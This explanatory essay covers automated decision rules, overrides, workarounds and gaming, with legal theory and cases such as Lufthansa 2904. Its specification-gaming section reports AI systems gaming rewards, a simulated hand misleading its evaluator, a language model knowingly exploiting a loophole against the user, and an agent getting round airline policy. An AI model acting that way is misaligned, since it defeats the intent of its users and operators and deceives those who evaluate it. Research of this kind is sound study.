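# How staff and customers get around automated decision systems that will not deviate from their rules

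## How an automated rule decides a case, and why it gets some cases wrong

A rule-based automated decision system is software that applies fixed rules to the recorded facts of a case and enforces the resulting decision. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies to calculate benefits, and hospitals to control which drugs a nurse can take from a cabinet. Employees who deal with customers often have little or no power to override the decision. The catchphrase "computer says no" describes this experience. Sutherland (2026), in *The ‘airport effect’ that’s ruining modern life*, dates its first recorded use to an East German film segment of the 1970s and its use as an idiom to the British comedy series *Little Britain* in 2004.

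In most cases the answer is acceptable and nobody thinks about the rule. The problem is the misfit case, in which following the rule defeats its intended purpose. Some systems then allow an override, a permitted and recorded departure from the system's decision. Where no override exists, or none works, staff and customers use workarounds, departing from the intended procedure to get past the obstacle and finish the job. A workaround differs from gaming, in which a person meets the letter of a rule to obtain something its purpose does not support. Which of these responses people can use depends a good deal on how the system reaches its decision.

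### From the situation to the locked till

An automated decision starts when a person or device records a few of the facts about a situation. The system applies its rule to these inputs to reach a decision, then enforces it. For example, it opens a till or keeps it shut, or it lets a form go through or blocks it.

Dutch speeding fines, which Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, show every step of an automated decision. A camera photographed the licence plate and registered the violation. Police staff entered the data into a computer, and the file went to a central collection agency, where software generated and sent the fine. The fine for driving, say, 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was fixed, whatever the hour, the weather or the driver's reason for hurrying. If the driver did not pay, a computer generated the collection steps. An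 official weighed the case only if the driver appealed to the public prosecutor, and few drivers did.

Most details of a situation are not recorded as inputs, so they cannot affect an automated decision, however much they matter. Before the Netherlands moved speeding from criminal to administrative law in 1990, a driver who could show convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing might get the prosecutor to reduce the fine. After the change, a missing sign was not an input, the law did not permit a reduction, and the agency could not make one. Sutherland, a columnist offering an opinion rather than a study, writes that few British traffic officers would fine a taxi driver £100 for doing 25 mph on a major road at two in the morning, but a speed camera can.

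Software can enforce a rule by withholding the next step, which a printed rulebook can't do. A printed rule has no effect until somebody acts on it, so a sensible clerk can choose not to enforce it. When software applies the rule, a clerk who thinks the result is absurd may be free to say so but have no way to override it.

Kate Cox described an example in *Ars Technica* in January 2020. A supermarket's scanner audit, a spot check on what a customer has scanned, required seven items from a customer who had bought two. Employees could not clear the audit with a reset or an override.

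Two rules conflicted. One set the number of items the audit had to cover before it counted as complete, and the other held up the sale until the audit was complete. Each rule makes sense alone, and they work together for a basket of ten. For a basket of two, the audit can never finish, so the sale can never go through. This can happen without anyone entering a false figure. An employee who looked at both items would have checked the entire purchase, which is a stricter audit than checking seven items out of forty. A programmer who had thought of small baskets could have avoided the deadlock with one line of code, requiring seven items or the whole basket, whichever is smaller (min(7, *n*) for a basket of *n* items).

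### Where the discretion went

The supermarket employees lacked discretion, the authority to decide a case on its merits. The classic account of discretion in public services is Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky wrote about public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or penalties. He argued that their routines and daily decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out". What a citizen received under a statute depended on the official who handled the case.

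Bovens and Zouridis asked how computers had changed that official's work. Their other Dutch case, student grants, shows the change happening gradually over several decades. In the early system, officials of the State Student Grants Department decided who was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to hear how they were getting on. The ministry regarded a grant as a favour more than a right.

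Computers arrived in student finance in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Their role grew because automating one step of a process requires the organisation to standardise the steps before it. A template for the decision letter needs fixed categories of decision, those categories need a standard assessment, and the assessment determines which facts to collect. By the early 1980s allocating officers could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and form-processing staff replaced the officers. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From about 1996 the form-processing staff began to disappear too, as applicants entered their own data and the agency got income figures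 directly from the tax authorities.

Bovens and Zouridis named the successive forms of organisation street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Their comparison comes down to this:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports the official | Leads the assessment | Decides |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
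| Staff on whom the organisation rests | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Official's discretion | Ample | Little | None |

In a fully system-level organisation, people still answer telephones and handle objections. They do not decide ordinary cases.

The discretion moved to the designers, who have to choose definitions, give vague terms a precise meaning and link one database to another. Those choices can be legally wrong. When the student finance agency translated the scheme for travel expenses into an algorithm, the administrative court rejected its interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that designers make policy much as Lipsky's officials did, except that designers don't meet the applicants and each choice they make applies to all of them.

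Responsibility has not always moved with the power to decide. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that in many workplaces employees who decide with the help of an algorithm remain responsible for the decision, though they usually had no say in introducing the algorithm and may only partly understand it. This describes counter staff well, since customers complain to them and employers hold them to account, but they do not control the rule.

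Before automation, officials did not always use their discretion well. The old Dutch grants office decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software that has no information about how a student arrived cannot judge him on that basis.

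Bovens and Zouridis restricted their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Laws with an if/then structure translate easily into software, unlike laws that tell an official to weigh several interests. Two Dutch agencies are also too few to show how common the change was. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later described "system-level bureaucracy" as the more accurate name for organisations that once employed masses of street-level staff, and extended the discussion to organisations that use data science to plan their interventions.

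### Why a fixed rule decides some cases wrongly

One argument against automated rules holds that even careful authors will produce a system that gets some cases wrong. It is stronger than the view, which critics sometimes imply, that every bad result comes from a careless programmer. The argument rests on four premises, each open to challenge.

Rules rely on proxies, which are measurable inputs that stand in for what the rule-maker cared about. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a law that sets the minimum driving age at sixteen. Its purpose is to have responsible drivers on the road, but responsibility is hard to measure at a licence office and age is easy, so the law uses age. Schauer calls the rule a generalisation and the purpose its background justification.

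The proxy a rule uses does not always match the rule's purpose. A minimum driving age is over-inclusive because it prohibits some people whom its purpose gives no reason to exclude, such as fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully. It is also under-inclusive, because it lets reckless forty-year-olds drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign has both faults, since it excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs. Complaints over-represent wrongful exclusions, because the guide dog's owner will protest at the door, while an applicant who receives a loan that the bank's own purposes did not support has good reason to keep quiet.

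The lawmakers who chose sixteen knew that the fit was loose and accepted it, but rule-makers cannot foresee every case in which a rule will fail to serve its purpose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how general words leave some borderline cases unsettled. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but its wording alone does not settle whether a child may drive an electric toy car there. Schauer applies the idea to the fit between a rule and its purpose. Even a rule that seems to match its purpose perfectly may fail in a circumstance "neither imagined nor imaginable" when it was written.

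Open texture remains a problem in software, even though a computer needs an exact definition, because somebody still has to settle the doubtful cases. A park keeper can decide about the toy car after seeing it, but a software designer has to decide in advance, usually without knowing that there is anything to decide.

The remaining premise is that the system enforces the rule without exception. Schauer contrasts two ways of using a generalisation. A particularistic decision-maker treats it as a rule of thumb and drops it when it gives a worse result than applying its purpose directly would. A rule-based decision-maker treats it as entrenched, so it remains a reason to decide a certain way even in cases where it is over- or under-inclusive. Between the two, Schauer places a decision-maker who looks for the best result each time but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. He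 stresses that these are points on a continuum. A waiter applying a "No dogs" rule can be anywhere on it, and he will probably let the guide dog in. Software with no built-in exception is at the rule-based end and cannot use judgement as the waiter can.

The system will therefore decide some cases wrongly if misfit cases come up. They may never come up when somebody applies a rule ten times a year, but rare circumstances will routinely come up in a system that handles a million cases.

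This conclusion does not establish how many errors occur, which differs from one system to the next and has to be measured. It also depends on what counts as wrong. Schauer distinguishes a result that fails the justification behind a particular rule from one that is wrong once every relevant consideration is taken into account. The supermarket audit fails the first test, which is narrower and stricter, because it blocked the check it existed to carry out. Sutherland's taxi driver is a less certain case. If the authorities wanted one limit at all hours so that nobody would have to argue about the traffic at 2 a.m., the fine may be harsh without defeating the rule's purpose.

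An automated system can also be brittle, meaning that it tends to fail abruptly on cases its designers did not provide for. If the audit always required seven items, a basket of seven would pass, but a basket of six would lock the till as completely as a basket of two. A human auditor who was one item short would carry on anyway.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

A machine can have the same structure, with a pilot in the clerk's place. On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people aboard, ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw and struck an embankment. One of the two pilots and one passenger died. The details below come from the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

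An A320 slows down after landing with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are wing panels that cut lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that open fully in flight can cause a crash, so the A320's logic kept both locked until the aircraft was on the ground.

No sensor measures "on the ground" as such. The designers used proxies, and for the spoilers they provided two alternatives. The spoilers would extend, once the pilots had selected them, if

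- the shock absorbers of both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or
- the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.

The thrust reversers would work only if the shock absorbers on both landing gear legs were compressed. The report gives two conflicting accounts of the condition for the wheel brakes. According to its history of the flight, they depended on a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its description of the braking system says that this condition did not apply and that the brakes needed a wheel speed above 0.8 of a reference value that the braking computer calculated.

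In an ordinary landing, both legs take the weight within moments of each other and the proxies work very well. On this flight, air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, and the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. By then a weather front was crossing the airport and the wind had shifted to blow from behind them. The tailwind at the start of touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

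The right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The crew believed that both legs were down. The pilot flying tried the wheel brakes, found they did not work and asked his colleague for help. Four seconds after the first contact, the reverser levers were at full but had no effect. According to the flight recorder, the left leg did not touch down until nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers were fully out two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that, with about 900 metres of runway left. It was raining heavily, and the tyres were aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres beyond it.

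The sequence was circular. At such a speed, the wings were still carrying part of the aircraft's weight, so the shock absorbers could not compress far enough until the lift fell. Spoilers reduce lift, but they could not open by that route until the shock absorbers compressed.

The investigators found that even in an emergency, the crew could not override the lock and operate the spoilers and reversers. The two captains in the cockpit each had more than 11,000 flying hours and believed they were on the runway, but they had no way to enter that information into the system.

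It is harder to say how much the lock contributed. The aircraft travelled about 755 metres between its right landing gear touching down and its left. The investigators estimated that, at the average braking it achieved, it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the lock's effect, because braking from the earlier point would have begun at a higher speed, but the distance covered during the delay was at least of the same order as the shortfall.

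Even so, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions. The pilots landed too fast and too far down the runway, with a tailwind well over the limit, when they could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. The commission said that the aircraft's design and gaps in the operating manual on landing distances also affected their actions. The accident shows that a carefully engineered rule with accurate inputs gave the wrong answer in a combination of circumstances its designers had not provided for, but it does not prove that the rule killed two people.

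### Three replies to the argument

An engineer's first response is likely to be that the rule needs more exceptions, and often it does. The min(7, *n*) repair would have freed the supermarket customer, and a restaurant can add "except guide dogs" to its sign. Exceptions help because, on Schauer's account, narrow categories are less likely to be over- or under-inclusive than wide ones. A better input can also help. Sutherland observes that drivers resent average-speed cameras less than fixed ones, because a driver can briefly exceed the limit to change lanes provided the overall speed is safe. Average-speed cameras are just as automatic, but they measure a better proxy for safe driving.

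An exception, however, is another rule, and its input is another proxy with its own misfits. The restaurant now has to recognise guide dogs by some mark, such as a harness, and will turn away a real one whose owner has left the harness at home. The A320's wheel-speed alternative was something like an exception, and it did not release the spoilers in time. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers give it content before people act or afterwards. A rule with four hundred exceptions is more complex than a rule with none, but lawmakers have still fixed all of its content beforehand. Adding exceptions therefore deals with the misfits somebody has noticed, but not with those nobody has thought of, which the premise about foresight covers.

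Another reply is that learned models solve the problem. Instead of having a programmer write "refuse if income is below this figure", a bank can fit a statistical model that combines many inputs to thousands of past loans. This probably reduces misfits in many settings, since more inputs allow finer distinctions. Bovens and Zouridis speculated that fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no, might make decision trees less rigid.

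A weaker form of the argument still holds. A learned model of this kind still uses only recorded inputs, so it cannot take the missing traffic sign into account. The outcome on which the bank trains it, such as repayment of past loans, is itself a proxy for what the bank wants. An applicant unlike anyone in the past data is the statistical equivalent of the basket of two. The bank also has to turn the model's score into a yes or a no, generally with a cut-off, so the decision again changes abruptly at a single value. Adensamer and colleagues go further and hold that algorithms necessarily leave no room for the judgement calls that human decision-making nearly always allows. That is fair for a score and a cut-off but too sweeping for newer AI agents that read a written policy and a customer's own explanation, although an ambiguous policy causes other difficulties for those agents. In either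 case, the premise about enforcement is decisive. If a learned model locks the till and no employee can unlock it, its errors are as final as those of a hand-written rule, and they may be harder to explain to the customer.

The most serious defence of rules is that their predictability is worth the errors. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a driver can know before setting out what it requires. An instruction to the police to "ensure safe driving" is a standard, and its content becomes definite only when an officer applies it to something a driver has already done. Kaplow argues in his economic analysis that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard if they can easily find out what the rule requires. A rule takes more effort to write, but a standard takes effort every time somebody applies it, which favours rules when there are many similar cases.

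Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. On this evidence, a half-automated office may be worse than a fully automated or fully manual one. As the cases of the seamstress and the student with the car suggest, handing cases back to officials would not necessarily produce fewer wrong decisions overall.

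Adensamer and colleagues, however, distinguish "retail bias", which comes from one person's skewed decisions, from "wholesale bias", which arises when one automated mechanism handles a whole population. The same distinction applies to errors in general. A harsh official affects the people whose cases they handle, and a colleague may decide differently, but a mistaken rule in software gives the same wrong answer to everyone it doesn't fit until somebody rewrites it. Bovens and Zouridis add that treating unlike cases equally can itself be arbitrary. They attribute the old bureaucracy's arbitrariness to partiality and the new one's to excessive rigidity.

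Schauer thinks writers often overstate the argument that rules are valuable because they make decisions certain and predictable. He prefers to think of rules as a way to allocate power, since a rule settles who gets to decide. On this view, the dispute over automated rules is partly about how far an organisation trusts its counter staff. A shop that gives its employees no working override has in effect decided not to trust them with exceptions, even if nobody there ever discussed it.

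Predictability is therefore a good reason to have fixed rules, but a much weaker reason to allow no exceptions. A driver can plan a journey around a speed limit while knowing that a prosecutor may reduce the fine if the sign was missing. The Warsaw investigators similarly recommended that the manufacturer analyse whether A320 crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the criteria in the aircraft's logic. They did not propose abolishing the ground test, which keeps both shut in the air.

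## Overrides, workarounds, gaming and fraud told apart

An emergency control that let A320 crews open the spoilers without passing the ground test would be an override, because the designers would have provided it for that use. Where nobody has provided one, people often reach the same result by another route, and observers then disagree about what to call it. "Workaround", "gaming" and "fraud" all carry some approval or blame, so it helps to settle the facts first. Four questions do most of the sorting:

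- Does the system permit the departure from its decision?
- Is the recorded input true?
- Does the result serve the rule's purpose?
- Who gains, and at whose expense?

An override can be identified by permission alone, because the system allows and records it. A workaround lacks that permission and may or may not involve a false input. For example, a doctor who gives a verbal order because the records system is too slow has entered nothing false. Gaming follows the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, so it needs neither a false entry nor a forbidden step. Fraud is deliberate deception for a gain to which the person has no right. Its legal definition varies between countries, but those two elements are the ones that matter at a shop counter.

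### A dented refrigerator

In an invented example, an appliance shop's till refuses any discount above 10% on goods classed as "new" but sets no limit on goods classed as "used". The owner wrote the rule to stop staff giving away profit on stock that would sell at full price. A new refrigerator priced at £400 has a dented door, and nobody will pay £360 for it, the lowest price the till accepts. The manager and a customer agree on £300.

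If the till has an override key, the manager turns it, types "dented door" and completes the sale. The record shows a new refrigerator, the real price and the name of the person who approved it. This is an override, though not necessarily a good decision. The manager would be abusing the key if he turned it for a brother-in-law who wanted an undamaged refrigerator, but that would also be an override.

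Suppose instead that the till has no override key, so the clerk changes the refrigerator's category to "used" and the till accepts £300. This is a workaround. The entry is false, since nobody has owned the refrigerator, and the shop did not create the "used" category for damaged stock. But the clerk gains nothing personally, and the shop sells something it could not otherwise have sold.

The clerk then makes the same entry for an undamaged refrigerator so that a friend can have it for £300. The shop loses £100 that another customer would have paid, and the sale is fraud. An auditor who saw only the till's records could not tell the helpful sale from the dishonest one, because the records don't show whether the door was actually damaged.

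Finally, a customer kicks an undamaged refrigerator while nobody is looking, points out the dent and gets the £300 price from a manager with a key. The system permits the discount, and "dented door" is accurate. But the discount defeats the rule's purpose, because the refrigerator would have sold for £400 if the customer had not damaged it.

| Version | Does the system permit it? | Is the input true? | Does the result serve the purpose? | Who gains? | Verdict |
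|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager uses the key for a dented refrigerator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shop and customer | Override |
| Clerk enters a dented refrigerator as "used" | No | No | Yes | Shop and customer | Workaround |
| Clerk enters an undamaged one as "used" for a friend | No | No | No | Friend, at the shop's expense | Fraud |
| Customer dents the door, manager uses the key | Yes | Yes | No | Customer, at the shop's expense | Gaming, perhaps also fraud |

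The customer who kicked the door also let the manager believe that the dent was already there, so "fraud" and "gaming" both fit, and the kick damaged the shop's property. A purer case of gaming would be a customer who bought the refrigerator at full price, returned it the next day under the shop's returns policy and bought it back as "used", all without lying or breaking anything. Legal scholars have debated whether it is wrong to arrange one's affairs to suit a rule, in settings well beyond shops.

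The helpful clerk's case is also open to dispute. "Used" has the open texture that Hart described, and if the shop's staff normally count damaged and ex-display goods as used, the entry is true and the clerk has applied the rule. Without the manager's agreement, though, the clerk would be making a pricing decision that the shop had reserved for somebody else. And if the word "used" on the receipt voids the manufacturer's guarantee, the customer, who was supposed to benefit, has lost that protection without knowing it.

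### How a workaround comes about

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes how an employee comes to make an entry like the clerk's. Alter, an information systems researcher, drew on more than 300 articles. He defined a workaround as a goal-driven change that people make to part of an existing work system to overcome, bypass or reduce the effect of something they see as preventing them or the system from reaching a goal. The obstacle may be a fault, an unusual case, an established practice or a manager's expectation.

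The definition has four preconditions: an existing process or policy, a goal, something a person might see as an obstacle, and the ability to imagine a way round it and carry it out. It excludes mistakes, because they are unintentional, as well as formal redesign projects and attacks by outsiders.

Alter's theory has seven steps, and the refrigerator clerk would go through them roughly as follows.

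1. People bring intentions, goals and interests to the work. The owner wants to protect profit, and the clerk wants to finish the sale.
2. The shop has a structure, which includes the discount rule, the sales targets, the rewards for staff and whatever checks might expose a false entry.
3. The clerk perceives a need for a workaround when the till refuses £300 and the customer is still waiting.
4. The clerk identifies possible workarounds and weighs their costs, benefits and risks, including the chance of detection and perhaps whether they are honest. This takes knowledge. A new employee may not know that "used" goods have no discount limit.
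5. The clerk selects one, or decides against all of them and sends the customer away.
6. The clerk develops and carries out the workaround. Here that takes seconds, but it can take months if somebody has to write software.
7. Consequences follow, some of them local, such as a completed sale, and some of them elsewhere, such as a stock report that lists a used refrigerator the shop never had.

The theory treats the false entry as a result of ordinary problem-solving, so it directs attention to things the owner can change, such as the discount rule, the sales targets and the checks, as well as to the clerk's character. The evidence for the sequence is weaker than the diagram suggests. Alter revised the theory repeatedly until it fitted the examples he had found, so their fit is not an independent test. He acknowledged that many of the original accounts lacked the detail to confirm the steps,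 and that his search had found no workarounds that people considered but never attempted, although the theory allows for them. *Understanding theory of workarounds in practice* (2019) sorted 20 later papers by the seven steps, which shows that the steps can be used to classify papers but not that people follow them.

Alter's definition also covers personal goals, so it includes the clerk who undercharges a friend. He was aware of this and contrasted two cases. An accountant who advises a client to split one large contract into two for a better tax deduction is doing competent work. A field technician who records their own mistake from last month as "customer error" is lying. Alter left the precise boundary between them outside the article's scope.

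### How loosely researchers use the word

Other researchers have drawn the boundary in different places, often without noticing. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 information systems papers that either defined the term or gave an example. They found five groups of definitions:

- deviations from set procedures
- actions that result from resistance
- using computing in ways its designers did not intend, or avoiding it
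- an alternative path to a goal when the usual path is blocked
- Alter's definition

Seven of the 36 papers that had workarounds as their main topic did not define the word at all.

The looser definitions of a workaround include some surprising behaviour. A definition that mentions only deviation from procedure would include mistakes, because it doesn't require intent. One paper counted any action arising from resistance as a workaround, including sabotage. Its examples included an employee who brought in computer viruses from a child's machine and people who pulled keys off keyboards. Another paper listed an "illegitimate" workaround in which hospital employees looked up the medical records of an Arizona congresswoman after she was shot, and lost their jobs for it.

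Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk argued that neither case fits the way most researchers use the word "workaround". They define it as another way to reach an official procedure's goal when something blocks that procedure, without fully removing the obstacle. The employees who read a famous patient's file out of curiosity were not pursuing a goal the hospital shared, since hospitals have no proper procedure for doing that. A doctor who borrows a colleague's password to treat a patient is using a workaround, because the hospital also wants the patient treated.

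This test sorts the refrigerator sales sensibly only if the goal is described carefully. "Selling a refrigerator" is a goal the shop provides for, but it covers both the sale to the friend and the sale of the dented refrigerator. "Selling a new refrigerator at 25% off" also covers both, and the shop doesn't provide for that goal. Separating the two sales requires saying that the shop's goal is to get what each refrigerator is worth, which amounts to answering the question about the rule's purpose.

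In their review, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found that managers sometimes know about a workaround and approve it because changing the software would cost too much. They still count it as a workaround, since the obstacle remains. The manager who agreed to £300 may be happy for the clerk to enter "used", but the till has no record that anyone approved an exception. A manager's consent partly settles the question of blame, but it doesn't turn a workaround into an override.

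Keeping mistakes separate is also useful in practice. *Factors leading to business process noncompliance* (2016), an observational study of the customer service department of an online platform company, reported that well-intended departures from the process had mostly positive effects, while carelessness and lack of knowledge did the most serious harm. The study covered only one department, but a manager there who counted every deviation as the same offence would have learned very little from the total.

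### Specification gaming

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples. Krakovna began the catalogue in April 2018 by bringing together cases from several lists (Krakovna, 2018, *Specification gaming examples in AI*).

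Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

The arm and the clerk who enters "used" both exploit a proxy for what the rule's author cared about. The till checks a category, and the reward formula measures a height. But the clerk satisfies the check in order to serve its purpose, while the arm satisfies the formula and defeats its purpose. The clerk's input is also false, whereas the bottom face of the block really was high. The arm is more like the customer who kicked the door, since both changed the physical situation until an accurate measurement produced the wrong result. The false entry is more like another case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, in which a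 simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought it had grasped the object.

The comparison also seems to fail because the clerk knows what the owner wanted, whereas the reward formula gave the robot arm no information about stacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the way designers specify the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

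Some language models, however, can identify the purpose of a request and still take the loophole. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Handing over several rings counted as compliance, none as refusal, and exactly one as taking the loophole. Llama-3.1-70B took the loophole in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it correctly chose "more than one" every time.

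The Qwen models, including versions trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tended to hand over more than one object instead of exploiting the loophole. The models that did exploit it gave away one object whether they had 10 or 10,000, whatever the object's price. Choi and colleagues would expect a person to be more generous with a one-cent paper clip than with something worth $100.

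These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers gave them conflicting instructions, so the results do not show how often a deployed system would behave this way. They do show that a system can game a specification even when it knows the purpose. They also make it harder to ignore who gains, because a model that keeps the rings fails the user but serves whoever told it to keep them. A system can also serve the customer against the operator's policy. In a simulated airline test, an AI agent used permitted steps to get a customer a flight change that the policy ruled out.

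### Work-to-rule

Staff can also defeat a rule's purpose by obeying it. In a work-to-rule, employees put pressure on an employer who relies on them to bend rules or do extra work, by following every rule exactly or doing only what their contract requires. According to Fortune's *What business can learn from Occupy Wall Street* (2012), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that following official procedures to the letter almost guarantees that work will stop.

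Alter (2015), in *Beneficial Noncompliance and Detrimental Compliance*, classifies work-to-rule as detrimental compliance, in a two-by-two table that separates compliance from noncompliance and beneficial from detrimental effects. Alter gives two examples. Teachers in Ontario stopped taking part in extracurricular activities, parent meetings and administrative meetings, which left them within their contracts but short of their usual duties. Operators in a nuclear control room, annoyed at being criticized for deviating from inadequate procedures in a test simulation, decided to follow the procedures to the letter. They crashed the simulator and received a penalty for "malicious procedural compliance".

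Clerks at the appliance shop who worked to rule would make no false entries and would turn away every customer who wanted a dented refrigerator. The owner would then see from the unsold stock how many sales had depended on the "used" category. Like gaming, working to rule meets the letter of the rule and defeats its purpose, but the aim differs. The customer who kicks the door wants the cheap refrigerator, while the clerks want the owner to see the unsold ones and do something about the problem.

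A slowdown of this kind is imperfect evidence that the rules are unworkable. Employees in a dispute have a reason to read ambiguous rules in the most obstructive way, and the Ontario teachers' action is better evidence of unpaid duties than of bad procedures. The nuclear operators' case is stronger, because they needed only to follow the procedures as written to get the strange results they expected.

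### Whether "reasonable" just means "what I wanted"

A sceptic could say that these distinctions all depend on someone's opinion of what outcome is reasonable, and that people find reasonable whatever they already wanted. The clerk wants to close the sale and the customer wants to pay £300, so naturally both think the owner's rule really supported what they wanted.

Alter faced this difficulty when deciding what counts as beneficial. He recognised that employees, customers, local managers and the enterprise may want different things, and he chose the enterprise's interests as his standard. In one case he listed as beneficial noncompliance, a doctor gave a false diagnosis code so that a patient's insurance would pay for a blood test it did not cover. The patient benefited and the test provided useful information, but the insurer paid for something its rules excluded. Whether the act counts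 as beneficial depends on which organisation is "the enterprise", the doctor's practice or the insurance company, and the insurer would probably call it fraud.

The objection is therefore a serious one against a general label such as "beneficial", but it is weaker against the narrower question of whether a result serves the purpose of a particular rule. Schauer distinguished that question from whether the result is right all things considered. Someone who thinks the patient deserved the test can still admit that the false code defeated the insurer's rule.

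In another of Alter's cases, a couple applied for a marriage licence on a Wednesday for a Sunday wedding. Because of a waiting period, the licence could not be issued until Friday, when the office would be closed for a local holiday. The waiting period was meant to discourage impulsive weddings, but this couple had planned theirs for months and had guests travelling across the country. The clerk consulted the city manager and issued the licence. Even someone who disapproved of the marriage could check those facts and agree that issuing the licence did not defeat the rule's purpose. The questions about permission and truth depend even less on personal opinion, since the clerk either had the city manager's approval or did not.

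In some cases the purpose itself is uncertain. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate undesirable solutions, such as the flipped block, from desirable ones, such as the surprising Move 37 that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and they place both on a spectrum. The appliance shop has a similar problem if its owner introduced the 10% limit because clerks had been favouring their friends. The purpose would then be to take pricing decisions away from clerks, and entering "used" would defeat it even when the dent was real. Somebody could ask the owner, but if the owner never thought about damaged stock, there may be no original intention to find, and the shop will have to decide now what it wants the rule to do.

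## The authorised override: when it exists, and why it is used too little or too much

If the appliance shop decides that damaged stock should be an exception, its owner can give the manager an override key. The key alone does not guarantee a sensible decision about a dented refrigerator. For an override to work, the person at the counter needs:

- a control that changes the decision
- the authority to use it
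- enough time to consider the case
- information about the case that the system lacks
- confidence that nobody will punish a reasonable use of it

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The list comes from Sterz and colleagues (2024), who hold that an operator needs a means of intervening, the information to understand and evaluate the system's decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions". An operator with fitting intentions is trying to protect the people the decision affects.

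A manager overrides the till's discount limit on a dented refrigerator because he can see the dent, which isn't in the till's record. A reviewer at head office who has only that record doesn't know about the dent, so he can only repeat the rule or guess. Understanding how the till reached its answer is useful, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

### When a condition is missing

The crew of Lufthansa flight 2904 had information the aircraft's systems lacked, but no control to release the spoilers. More often, a control exists but someone else holds it. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades according to each school's past results. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group with no power to change how the regulator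 applied the algorithm.

The lack of time is most visible in content moderation, where contractors have seconds to judge each item that software has flagged as harmful. They can overrule the software but have little chance to find out whether it is wrong.

Even people with time and information may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience, although the evidence they needed was in the image. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a simple explanation. A simple explanation of the system's reasoning may discourage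 the operator from looking at the patient.

The operator's aims matter too. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax data and sent debt notices where the two disagreed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for the number issued, and many employees approved them without proper review. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes, tested 1,400 professionals in experiments on hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A customer therefore cannot assume that an employee with the power to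 override a decision will be on their side.

### The Polish job centres

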